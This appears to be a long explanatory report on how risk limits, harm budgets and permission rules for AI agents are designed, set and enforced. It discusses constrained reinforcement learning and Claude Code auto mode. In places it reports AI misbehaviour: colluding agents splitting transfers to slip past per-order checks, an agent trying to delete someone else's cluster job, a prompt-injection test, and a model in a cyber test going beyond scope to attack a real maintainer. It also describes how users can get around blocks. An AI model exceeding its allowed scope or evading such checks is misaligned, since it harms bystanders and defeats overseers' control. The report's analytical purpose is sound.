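A common way to solve it is to put a price, λ, on cost and train the agent to maximize reward minus λ × cost. At a price of 1, an action that earns 10 points and costs 6 is worth taking. At a price of 2 it isn't. During training, the price adjusts itself:

new λ = max(0, λ + β × (estimated cost − κ))

where β sets how fast it moves. If the agent's average cost is above the cap, harm becomes more expensive and the agent learns to avoid it. If the average is below the cap, the price falls and the agent can pursue its task more freely.

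The cap normally applies to an average over many runs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee that any particular run stays below the cap. For example, an agent that causes no harm in 99 runs and 1,000 units of harm in the hundredth averages 10 units per run, so it satisfies a cap of 10. A cap of zero is the exception, because harm can't be negative and so averages zero only if practically every run causes none.

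Many of these methods train a policy for one value of κ, so a principal who wants a different limit has to train again. Bai and colleagues avoid this by making the cap an input to the model. They train the model on recorded runs, with each step labeled with the reward and cost still to come. When the agent is in use, the operator enters the total cost she will accept. After each step, the system subtracts the cost that occurred, and the model chooses its next action based on what is left.

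One trained policy per task was tested at three different caps on simulated robots and cars. In the largest group of tasks, the average cost was 95% of the cap, but the policy exceeded the cap in four of the 17 tasks, once reaching almost 2.5 times the cap. This is partly because the model imitates its data, so asking for a high reward and a low cost does not reliably produce both if few recorded runs combined them.

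Other recent methods adjust the penalty for harm while the agent is working. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the system compares the harm from completed episodes with the budget, then makes harmful actions more or less likely. A principal still has to choose a sensible number, which may have to differ by task. When *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied the same cap of 20 to six simulated tasks, reward fell almost to zero on two of them with every method tested. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which lets users set the budget, says that choosing it may take domain knowledge or calibration.

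Changing what counts as harm is harder than changing how much harm is allowed. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, say that current methods adapt poorly when the cost function changes. They propose keeping costs in a separate set of weights that developers can update without retraining the whole network. A company that starts to count privacy leaks as harm would face this problem, even if its dollar limit stayed the same.

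Language-model agents can also learn to follow a changeable budget, at least for resources. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) gave agents budgets for steps, tokens or calls to other software, and told them at every turn how much remained. Even so, before budget training, the larger of two models completed only 37% of its tasks within a 36-step budget. Penalizing overspending during training improved this considerably, and the agents adapted to budgets they had never seen, but no training method produced perfect compliance.

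Harm is harder to count than steps or tokens, so an agent would probably follow a harm budget less closely than a step or token budget. Training an agent to stay within a harm budget can reduce the number of proposals that exceed the limit, but something outside the agent still has to check its proposals.

### Many small risks

Every form of limit can fail if it applies only to one action at a time. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 independent actions, each with a 0.1% chance of causing harm. All of them are far below a 5% cap. The probability of at least one harm is

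1 − (1 − h)^T = 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

where h is the chance of harm per action and T is the number of actions. The risk builds up almost in proportion at first, to 9.5% after 100 actions and 18.1% after 200. Nagaraj and Lee use the same formula and say that the risk grows faster than in proportion, but the formula gives slightly slower growth.

The expected number of harms is T × h, which here is one. *Green SARC* (2026) gives the corresponding bound for agents with spending budgets. If each approved action has at most a probability δ of breaching its budget, the expected number of breaches over K approved actions is at most Kδ. These expected numbers hold whether or not the actions are independent, but the 63% figure assumes independence. If all 1,000 actions rely on the same faulty backup, they may either all go well or all fail. The chance of any harm would then be only 0.1%, but all 1,000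 harms would happen at once.

Losses in dollars add up in the same way. In the storage example, the agent could delete a set of old backups without asking because the expected harm was $400, under the $500 limit. If it deleted 1,000 such sets, the total expected harm would be $400,000, and the agent would still not have asked anyone.

The problem gets worse when a company runs many agents. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, for a company willing to put $250,000 at risk in a trading day. A price alert gave all of them a reason to buy at once. Every order passed its own check, but the company exceeded its overall limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents and the same overall limit, the factor was 48.

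### Budgets that run down

One remedy is a cumulative budget, which caps the total estimated harm over a period. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's version works much like a bank account:

1. Before an action, the system estimates the loss that would remain after any refund or repair. It uses a cautious figure, which the real loss should exceed only 5% of the time.
2. If that charge plus everything already spent or reserved is more than the budget, the action does not go ahead.
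3. Otherwise the system reserves the amount, and counts it as spent once the action is complete.
4. If someone cancels the action or successfully reverses it, the amount goes back into the budget.

In the simulation, the budget kept actual losses at about half the company's limit, however many agents there were. Splitting a large action into small ones didn't get around the budget. When colluding agents broke a $1.5 million transfer into pieces, all of it passed the per-order checks, but only $459,000 passed the budget. These results assume that the system charged the correct amounts. When it charged half of what it should have, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs.

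The account should charge for estimated harm rather than harm that has already happened. Bai and colleagues and Lamb and colleagues subtract actual costs, which works for tokens because every step uses some, but works badly for rare harms. An agent that took action B once a day would probably go its first year without a loss, so its budget would stay full until it lost a million dollars. Charging B's expected loss of $1,000 each time would use up a $10,000 budget in ten days. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a circuit breaker that stopped all the agents once observed losses reached the limit. It stopped them at 1.03 times the limit when it received loss information immediately, but losses reached 2.2 times the limit when the information arrived late.

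The principal also has to decide when the budget resets. A short period limits sudden bursts, but limiting slow campaigns takes a longer one. When a simulated attacker spread its actions over three periods, 72% of the campaign got through, because each reset renewed the budget. A rolling window, such as the past 30 days, would avoid the reset, though a patient attacker could still pace its actions to stay within the budget.

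A fixed period can make an agent behave oddly near the end. Suppose the storage agent has a budget of $2,000 a month and deletes five sets of old backups on the first day, at $400 each. For the rest of the month it has to ask even about temporary files with an expected harm of $2, though they are no more dangerous than before. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, ordinary orders stalled after a burst had used up the budget. Letting an authority approve up to 50 extra actions per period restored 93% of that traffic and added $75,000 of exposure. Those approvals went into a separate account, so the company could see which risks someone had deliberately accepted.

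An agent may also become too cautious as it approaches the limit. Lamb and colleagues found that a flat penalty for any overspending generally produced the best compliance but fewer completed tasks, and they suspect it made agents hesitant near the limit. An agent with much of its budget left before a reset may instead take risks it would have declined earlier. Unspent allowance is worth nothing after the reset, so an agent that maximizes reward under a cap has no reason to save it.

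Systems have alternatives to stopping when money runs short. The system in *Insuring Every Action* (2026) switches to a safer action or escalates when the price of a proposal exceeds the remaining reserve. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) includes a way to reduce an agent's permissions in steps, down to read-only access. Pan and colleagues let the agent try a few alternatives and end the task with a safe default response if none fits.

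Their system combines a shared budget with a measure similar to CVaR that gives the most weight to the worst outcomes. They tested it against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, attacks succeeded 42% of the time against the full system and 63% of the time against an agent with no defense. Replacing the CVaR-like measure with an average raised the success rate to 69%, and removing the budget raised it to 74%. Oddly, both weakened versions did worse than no defense at all, which makes it hard to say how much each part contributes.

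### Hard limits

A hard limit, or outright ban, differs from a very large penalty for harm because a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. Nagaraj and Lee describe this as the difference between "not for sale" and "very expensive". *SB-TRPO* (2025) similarly argues that any cap above zero during training explicitly permits some unsafe behavior, so its method aims for zero.

However, learned policies are least reliable at that setting. The agents in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stayed within most of the budgets they were given but exceeded those close to zero, where even a small prediction error is larger than the budget. A ban therefore has to be enforced outside the model, either with software that blocks the action or by withholding the permission to take it.

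Nagaraj and Lee, who both work at the US Federal Reserve, offer a mathematical argument that some irreversible harms require prevention. In their example, the limit is $2,500 for the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions. Irreversible transfers of at least $50,000 each occur in about 0.59% of sessions. Those sessions make up 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss there is at least 59% of $50,000, or nearly $30,000. Better detection and reversal could eliminate every other loss without changing that figure. In general, prevention is necessary if

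θ × min(1, p/(1 − τ)) > B

where θ is the smallest irreversible loss, p is its probability, τ sets the tail as before, and B is the limit. The transfers in their simulation were usually larger than the minimum, and the average loss in the tail was about $148,000. The cheapest set of controls that met the limit made 99% of these transfers impossible. The numbers are illustrative, but the inequality doesn't depend on them.

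The lower bound assumes that nobody can review an irreversible action in time to stop it. That is true of monitoring after the fact, as with the PocketOS database, which was gone in nine seconds, but not if the agent has to wait for approval. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result is "not a universal law" and that the bound is multiplied by 1 − q if review blocks the action with probability q.

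With their figures, reviewers would have to stop about 92% of the transfers to bring the lower bound under $2,500, and about 98% to bring the simulated tail under that amount. Approval in advance can therefore replace a ban in principle, but only if reviewers stop nearly all of the transfers. They would probably struggle to do that if they approved 97% of the requests they saw, as users of Claude Code do.

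The conclusion also depends on the form of the limit. Because all the transfers fall within the worst 1% of sessions, their average cost over all sessions is 1% of $148,000, or $1,480. A $2,500 cap on expected loss per session would allow them. But such a cap is hard to defend when there are many sessions. Nagaraj and Lee calculate that a tolerance of one catastrophe per thousand sessions would permit 1,000 catastrophes a year at a company that runs a million sessions a year.

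Prevention also has drawbacks. Somebody has to identify the dangerous kind of action in advance, and whether an action is irreversible can depend on the circumstances. Deleting a database, for example, is reversible if a good copy exists. A complete ban on irreversible actions may also make a payments agent useless, since many payments are irreversible. Nagaraj and Lee suggest sending irreversible actions through a separate system that has its own authorization and that the agent does not control. The company could let the agent pay known suppliers up to $1,000 per session and send all other payments through that system. The agent could still pay the wrong supplier, but its payments in one session could not breach the $2,500 limit.

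## Who sets the limit, and how far they may move it

Somebody has to choose the limit, such as the $2,500 in Nagaraj and Lee's payments example or the $500 in the storage example. The agent's user, her employer, the agent's developer and the people it could harm may all prefer different figures. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask the prior question of whose attitude to risk an agent should act on. The agent could be a proxy that copies its user's attitude, or an off-the-shelf tool whose attitude the developer has fixed.

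### Proxies and tools

Copying the user's attitude to risk makes most sense when an agent acts in her name. If an agent writes a manager's emails and arranges her meetings, other people treat what it does as her doing, so an agent that takes gambles she would refuse misrepresents her. Many people also care about risk itself, as well as results. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client whose financial adviser stakes her retirement savings on a wild bet and ends up with slightly more than a safe investment would have earned. She has lost no money, but if she also cares about how much risk people take with her savings, the adviser has still deprived her of something. A developer who overrides a user's risk preference for her own good could be accused of paternalism.

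The argument for tools is that people's attitudes to risk can defeat their own aims. Someone who always picks the safest investment will almost certainly retire with less than someone who accepts some risk. In figures from the brokerage Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested in 1970 grows by 2014 to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one, with maximum losses along the way of 14% and 44% respectively. A customer can compare such records before choosing, but an agent fitted to one person has no comparable record. A tool's developer can also leave out reckless options, which matters most when other people would get hurt. For example, a self-driving car fitted to an owner who dreads being late might drive 30 mph over the speed limit.

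Between full deference and full control by the developer, Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven grades of developer influence:

1. The agent copies the user's attitude completely.
2. It copies the user's attitude unless the developer considers that attitude unreasonable.
3. It starts from a default that the user can partly adjust.
4. It takes on the attitude common in the user's demographic group.
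5. The user picks from a menu of agents, each with a fixed attitude.
6. The developer fixes the attitude but varies it by context, so that an agent is more careful with investments than with restaurant bookings.
7. Every user gets the same attitude in every context.

A risk limit that a principal can set anywhere below the developer's maximum is closest to grade 2. If the principal could choose only $100, $500 or $2,500, the limit would be closer to grade 5. Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards treating agents as tools. OpenAI funded their work, and their conclusion leaves more control with developers, but it rests partly on evidence that people's attitudes to risk are hard to measure.

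### How a risk attitude differs from a risk limit

Two people can agree on how good each outcome would be and how likely it is, and still choose differently. In one of Clatterbuck and colleagues' examples, Nate and Kate both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and both put their chance of getting a table there at 50%. Nate takes the chance, while Kate goes to the mediocre restaurant, where she is sure of a table.

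Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. On those figures it tells both of them to try the fashionable restaurant. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed an alternative, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), that leaves room for Kate's choice. For a gamble with two outcomes,

REU = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

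where p is the probability of the better outcome. The person is certain to get at least the worse outcome, and r(p) is the weight she gives to her chance of doing better. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², she is risk-averse, because she gives any chance short of certainty less than its full weight.

A coin toss pays $200 on heads and costs $100 on tails. A risk-neutral person values it at −100 + 0.5 × 300 = $50 and accepts. Someone who squares the probability of heads values it at −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25 and declines. An exponent above 1 makes a person risk-averse, and one below 1 makes her risk-seeking. Clatterbuck and colleagues reverse this rule in one place, but their calculation is correct.

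Now suppose that deleting the old backups in the storage example would save $600. There is still a 2% chance that it costs $20,000, so the expected harm is $400 and the agent may go ahead under its $500 limit. Whether deletion is worthwhile depends on the attitude the agent acts on:

- Risk-neutral: −19,400 + 0.98 × 20,000 = $200, so it deletes the backups.
- Risk-averse, with r(p) = p²: −19,400 + 0.9604 × 20,000 = −$192, so it keeps them.

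A risk attitude thus helps determine what the agent proposes, taking the benefits into account, while a risk limit determines who decides on the proposal, regardless of the benefits. A person's limit also doesn't reveal her attitude to risk. She may choose $100 because she hates losses, or because she is comfortable with risk but distrusts the estimates.

### Measuring how much risk people accept

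The simplest way to find out someone's attitude to risk is to ask. The economist Thomas Dohmen and colleagues surveyed about 22,000 Germans on how willing they were to take risks. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that the answers predicted behavior in experiments with real money.

Economists more often use a price list, a series of choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. In a well-known version by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, the safer gamble pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first choice, each gamble has a 10% chance of paying its higher prize, and that chance rises by ten percentage points with each later choice. A risk-neutral person picks the safer gamble four times and then switches to the riskier one. Between 56% and 81% of participants, depending on the condition, were risk-averse.

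Others present single choices between lotteries, which take less effort but provide less information. Dohmen's team, for instance, asked people how much of a €100,000 prize they would put into an asset equally likely to double or halve in two years.

An agent could also observe what its user does, for example by reading her trading app records. Those choices are real, but the records may omit which alternatives she considered. If she never looked at a cheaper stock, the agent could wrongly infer that she had rejected it.

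Different methods of measuring risk aversion give different results. People are more risk-averse when they sell a lottery than when they buy one, and they respond differently when they choose between gambles than when they put a price on them. Holt and Laury's later review found that even the ranking of people from most to least cautious changes with the method. An agent might therefore judge one user more cautious than another using a price list, but reach the opposite conclusion using a different test.

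Hypothetical choices also predict real ones poorly. Holt and Laury found that people were more risk-averse when the payoffs were real. Their caution increased with the stakes when they played for real money but stayed about the same when the money was imaginary. This suggests that a principal who only imagines losing $20,000 will tend to set the limit too high. She may do better to start with a low limit and revise it after some experience. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad outcome the agent could state how likely that outcome had been and ask whether the user still wants it to make such decisions, although someone who has just lost money may overreact.

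A person's attitude towards risk also varies between areas of life. In Dohmen's data, attitudes in driving, health, money and other areas correlated at around 0.5, and a single underlying trait explained about 60% of the variation. That is enough to classify people roughly, but much still depends on context. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore propose asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, sorting the users into five categories, and letting the agent adjust within each area. The most cautious travelers would arrive six hours before an international flight and the boldest one hour before. They haven't tested the scheme. A principal who sets a risk limit directly can skip the sorting, but she should probably set separate limits for separate areas, because her attitude may differ between them.

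### One choice, or thousands of choices

Even if every agent perfectly copied its user's attitude to risk, the combined results could be bad, so it matters whom an agent acts for. Johanna Thoma calls this question the "moral proxy problem" in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. An agent could act for the individual user who would otherwise have made the choice, or for someone who controls many agents, such as a developer or regulator. Thoma argues that the two perspectives can justify different choices even when everyone agrees on the probabilities and the value of each outcome.

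Suppose a rescue center can save one person for certain at one accident, or take a 50% chance of saving three at another. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but many conscientious rescuers would choose the first, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. Now suppose a developer must program the same choice for 100 independent emergencies. A cautious program looks hard to defend here, because it saves 100 people, while a risk-neutral one saves 150 on average and has a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

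The backups raise the same problem. Suppose a company sells the storage agent to 10,000 customers, each with one set of old backups. As before, deleting a set saves $600 and has a 2% chance of costing $20,000.

| If the agent deletes the backups | One customer | All 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected net gain | $200 | $2 million |
| Chance of a net loss | 2% | Less than one in a billion |
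| Typical outcome | Gains $600 | About 9,800 gain $600 and 200 lose $19,400 |

A customer with the risk-averse attitude above would keep the backups, but the seller, looking at the total, would have the agent delete them. The seller can't tell her that everyone is better off under its policy, because the total gain goes mostly to other people and her own odds haven't changed. Thoma stresses that such cases are not coordination problems, in which each user would benefit from a common rule.

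There are good reasons to side with the user. She decides to deploy the agent, often has to supervise it, and lives with what happens. If others will hold her responsible, it seems unfair for the agent to make choices that make sense only across thousands of customers. Reasonable people also differ about risk, which gives companies and governments a reason to let each person choose. But the developer does make thousands of choices at once, and to build cautious agents it would have to ignore that the total result will almost certainly be worse. Thoma doesn't say which perspective should win in general, but argues that someone has to pick one in each case before the design can begin. The conflict between perspectives also makes shared responsibility awkward, because one party may be able to justify a policy that the other would have rejected.

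This result depends largely on the choices being independent. Suppose instead that the 2% is the chance that the agent has a flaw that makes it misjudge every customer's backups. Then the seller has a 98% chance of gaining $6 million for its customers and a 2% chance of losing them $194 million. The average is still $2 million, but now the seller has as much reason for caution as any single customer. Copies of one model are likely to share mistakes, so developers should be slow to assume that a large number of choices makes their agents' risks safe.

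Users sometimes face many risks too. A single coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750 may be unattractive, but 100 tosses gain $12,500 on average, with about a 7% chance of an overall loss. A user whose agent takes thousands of small, independent risks has less reason to be averse to each one.

### People who bear the harm but set no limit

In the storage example, the customer who takes the risk at least gets the savings, but in another of Thoma's cases all the risk falls on other people. A self-driving car is approaching someone who is stumbling at the roadside. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing that person, while changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. The car's passenger is safe either way. Changing lanes has the lower expected number of deaths, 0.002 against 0.003, but Thoma thinks many drivers would stay in lane to rule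 out killing two people. Over 100,000 such encounters, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

If a self-driving car adopts its owner's attitude to risk, that attitude determines which strangers are at risk, and the strangers have no say. Minimizing expected deaths doesn't settle what is fair to them either. Thoma points out that expected utility theory treats harming one particular person for certain and tossing a coin to decide which of two people to harm as equally good, though the coin toss seems fairer.

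The developer could speak for these people. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers of agents have moral duties to society as well as to their customers. They cite the British case *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), which established a duty to take reasonable care not to injure people whom one's acts closely and directly affect. It is less clear how much risk these duties allow. Buchak proposes that anyone choosing for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should assume the most cautious reasonable one. For example, a carpool driver with broken seat belts needs every passenger's permission to drive without fixing them, but she doesn't need permission to stop and fix them, even if that makes everyone late.

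Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this rule treats exposure to a loss as worse than missing an opportunity, which assumes a strong aversion to risk. The objection is strong when an agent invests a user's money, because the user loses out if the agent is too cautious. It is weaker when the user would gain and a stranger would be harmed. But the rule doesn't help with the self-driving car, which endangers someone whatever it does.

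An agent could give outsiders some protection by counting their losses separately from the customer's. The customer could then set the limit on her own losses, while the developer or the law set the limit on harm to others. Claude Code already has a simple version of this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name on a shared computing cluster and tried to delete it, though the job could have belonged to someone else. One of Claude Code's default rules therefore blocks the agent from changing shared resources or jobs that it didn't create.

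Some harms to outsiders come from many actions combined. Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that agents will beat people without agents to concert tickets and apartments, or that many risk-seeking agents will drive up prices. Cautious buyers would then be like careful drivers in Chicago, where traffic sometimes moves at 20 mph over the speed limit and going slower is dangerous. This could happen even if every purchase were well within its limit, so only someone who can see and regulate the whole market could do much about it.

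### Limits inside limits

One way to give all these parties a say is to nest their limits. The law sets the outermost limit, the developer sets one within it, then the employer, then the user. Each may tighten the limit above but not loosen it, so the agent follows the smallest:

effective limit = min(law, developer, employer, user)

If the developer allows up to $10,000 and the employer up to $500, a user who chooses $100 gets $100, and a user who chooses $2,000 gets $500. Similarly, an action is forbidden if any of the four parties has set a hard limit against it. If the parties use different measures, such as expected loss and worst-case loss, the action has to stay within every party's limit.

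This rule settles part of Thoma's problem. The cautious storage customer can keep her backups whatever the seller thinks of the total, and the burden of her caution falls mostly on her. A reckless customer can't impose her attitude to risk on others. The rule doesn't help with the self-driving car, because neither option is simply the tighter one.

Nesting can also make an agent too cautious. If each party adds a safety margin because it doesn't know about the others' margins, the smallest limit may be lower than any of them would have chosen alone. The user can still escalate a single action, but only the party that set the binding limit can raise it permanently, so she needs to be able to find out who that is.

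### What users and administrators can change in Claude Code

Claude Code has something close to nested limits in its auto mode, where a separate model reviews actions in the user's place. There is no numerical limit. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that the reviewing model follows rules in ordinary English, which people can edit in three main areas:

- The trust boundary names the code repositories, storage and internet domains that count as the company's own. By default it includes only the folder the agent is working in and the online repositories linked to it.
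- Block rules name actions to stop, such as changes to production infrastructure.
- Exceptions name actions to permit although a block rule would otherwise stop them, such as releasing software to a test environment that resets every night.

Administrators can distribute rules to the whole company through managed settings, and individual developers can add their own. How firm a rule is depends on its type.

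| Rule | Effect in auto mode | How a user can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Deny rule in managed settings | Blocks the action before the reviewing model sees it | No override in Claude Code |
| Hard block | The reviewing model is meant to block the action even if the user asks for it | Leave auto mode or run the command herself |
| Soft block | The reviewing model blocks the action by default | Add an exception, or ask for that exact action |
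| Ask rule | Claude Code always asks the user first | Approve the request |

A user can override a soft block only by asking for the specific action. Asking Claude to "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't.

Claude Code lets a developer loosen some of her employer's limits, whereas a strictly nested system would only let her add to them. She can't remove a rule that her employer set in managed settings, but she can add a personal exception that overrides the employer's soft block. Anthropic acknowledges that this combination of rules is "not a hard policy boundary" and tells administrators to use a deny rule for anything that must never run.

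Anthropic's own limits are also partly optional. Anthropic designed the reviewing model never to approve data exfiltration, which means sending a company's code or secrets to an outside party. But that rule is in an editable list of hard blocks. If someone writes her own list and leaves out the marker "$defaults", her list replaces the built-in one, so she can remove a more important restriction while trying to add one. Anthropic warns about this prominently.

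Administrators can also choose the mode in which sessions start, or turn auto mode off. According to Anthropic's page on permissions, they can disable the mode that skips permission prompts too, and users can't reverse either ban if it is in managed settings. This removes one way around a hard block, but users can still run the command by hand. Anthropic reports that Garner Health, a health company, used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

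A user can tell Claude during a session not to upload any code until she has reviewed it, and the reviewing model will enforce that. But long sessions get condensed to save space, and the restriction may be lost if her message drops out. The reviewing model ignores auto mode settings stored in a project's own folder, because otherwise anyone who shared a project could loosen the rules by including exceptions that suited them.

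The defaults matter most because many users will never edit them. As first described, auto mode blocked the agent from uploading changes directly to a project's main branch, the shared version that other work builds on. Anthropic now allows these uploads by default, though the reviewing model still checks what the changes contain. This loosened the limit for any company that had relied on the old default, without any action on its part. A company that wants a person to approve every upload has to add an ask rule, which catches only commands that begin with the expected words.

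OpenAI's Model Spec divides authority in a similar way, but it guides the model itself rather than a separate reviewer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reported that an earlier version put OpenAI's rules first, then instructions from the developer building on the model, then the user's.

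OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI still sets firm boundaries, and within them models should serve what people value and treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of that. This approach may produce better decisions in situations no rule anticipated, but it gives an employer less certainty than a deny rule in Claude Code, because the model has to judge what she would want and she can't look up the answer in a settings file.

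### Developers' own limits

Developers can hardly stay neutral about risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that even deferring to users is a gamble, in which a developer weighs satisfied customers against the chance that some of them will use its agents recklessly. Few developers have said how much risk they themselves accept.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI developers on 65 criteria. These policies cover catastrophes such as AI-enabled biological weapons, not smaller harms such as lost backups, but one would expect a developer to state its risk tolerance in them. All twelve scored below 25% on defining that tolerance. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. The scoring did not always require precise probabilities. For one criterion, it could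 be enough to describe an unacceptable scenario or to give a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

A developer that states no risk tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it builds. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders then have trouble judging whether that tolerance is too high, or noticing when it rises. For example, xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its policy and removed them from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so their standards could all weaken together.

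The review has limitations. Its authors work at SaferAI, which helped write one of the twelve policies. They scored published commitments, not what companies do internally, and a developer could have a precise tolerance that it keeps private. In February 2026, Anthropic also replaced the policy they had scored.

The law does not reliably supply the missing figure either. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, so it holds companies to limits they wrote themselves. What counts as a violation is still unclear, and violations will be especially hard to establish when a company has promised only to keep risk "acceptable".

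## How the harm of a proposed action is estimated

Applying any of these limits requires an estimate of the proposed action's harm. AI agents have no equivalent of the military's tables, so a principal has to choose another way to estimate it, such as a fixed scoring formula, the agent's own judgment, a separate model that reviews each action, or a statistical bound that assumes the worst plausible case.

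### Fixed scores

The cheapest estimator is a formula that somebody fills in before the agent starts work. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose one for financial institutions:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the agent's impact, the greatest harm that a wrong output could cause, scored from 1 to 10. An agent that only looks up information scores 1, while one that can place trades without human confirmation scores 10. A is the agent's autonomy, which ranges from 1 if a person must approve every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions.

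Each of the agent's tools adds 0.5 to T if it reads internal data, 1 if it reads external data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes, and 5 if it makes irreversible changes. T cannot exceed 20, so the highest possible R is 38. An R of at least 28.5 puts the agent in the top risk tier, and an R below 15.2 puts it in the bottom tier.

Suppose the company gives the storage agent an impact of 7. Its autonomy is 4, the level for agents that escalate exceptions and otherwise act without review. It has one tool that reads internal data, one that makes reversible changes and one that deletes permanently, so T = 0.5 + 2.5 + 5 = 8. Its score is

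R = 0.6 × (7 × 4) + 0.4 × 8 = 16.8 + 3.2 = 20

which is in the middle tier.

The formula rates whole agents, so the agent scores 20 whether it proposes to delete a scratch file or the shared database. A principal can't compare that score with a limit on single actions, though the score could help her decide how strict a limit to give each agent. Scoring each action by its tool would still give both deletions the same score, because the agent would use the same delete tool for both.

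The formula also leaves out the probability of harm. Autonomy partly accounts for it, since mistakes are more likely to do damage when nobody is watching. Multiplying impact by autonomy gives 10 both for a trading agent with an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 1 and for an unwatched agent with an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 5. Giving both agents the same score is reasonable only if the people who approve the trades would catch the bad ones.

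Narayanan and Nagaraj cap T because otherwise a harmless agent with many read-only tools could outrank a dangerous one with few. One of their examples, an agent that indexes documents with 60 read-only tools, scores 9.2 and stays in the bottom tier. The breadth of an agent's tools alone can still raise its tier unless it starts well below a boundary, although Narayanan and Nagaraj claim this can never happen. An agent with an impact of 6 and an autonomy of 2 scores 7.2 without tools and 15.2 with 40 read-only ones, which is just enough for the middle tier. In their list of 17 agents, the one that prepares capital reports gets 24 points for impact and autonomy, and the 5 points for its tools lift it from the middle tier to the top.

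A formula that adds up many factors can also hide one serious danger among several minor ones. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) avoids this by basing an agent's risk level on its worst rating. It rates agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility and "blast radius" (how many people a mistake could affect). A single 3 makes an agent high-risk, and only an agent with a 1 on every dimension is low-risk. The framework also averages the ratings, but under these rules the average never changes the result.

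This method is strict. Of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues rate, none is low-risk. Four are high-risk and three are medium-risk, including a code-completion tool that only makes suggestions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings also depend on who assigns them. They give their typical payments agent a 1 for its authority to act, though their scale assigns a 3 to "full transaction execution authority", and a 3 would have made that agent high-risk.

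A fixed score is easy to check, and an agent can't lower it by arguing. But it describes the agent only as it was when someone filled in the form, so Liu and colleagues advise reassessing whenever the agent's capabilities, tools or setting change.

### The agent's own estimate

An agent can estimate the harm of each action it proposes. It has usually read the relevant files and worked out the plan, so it has more information than any reviewer. The storage agent, for instance, could report that nobody has opened the database for months and that a recent backup exists.

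However, whatever led the agent to a bad plan can also distort its estimate of the harm. Anthropic lists four reasons a coding agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and go beyond what the user wanted, misunderstand what an action will affect, follow instructions planted by an attacker, or pursue a goal of its own. An agent that mistakes a shared database for a test copy, for example, will report that deleting it is harmless.

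In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could solve hacking challenges with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In the worst case, the model tried to attack the maintainer of a real software project who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

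Mythos 5 had described its targets as "personas" that belonged to the exercise, so one possible explanation was that it had underestimated the harm and would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this. When a task runs too long for a model to process the whole record at once, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They then let Mythos 5 continue the task with simulated tools, which could not reach the internet. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be within the scope of the test and whether it would harm anyone.

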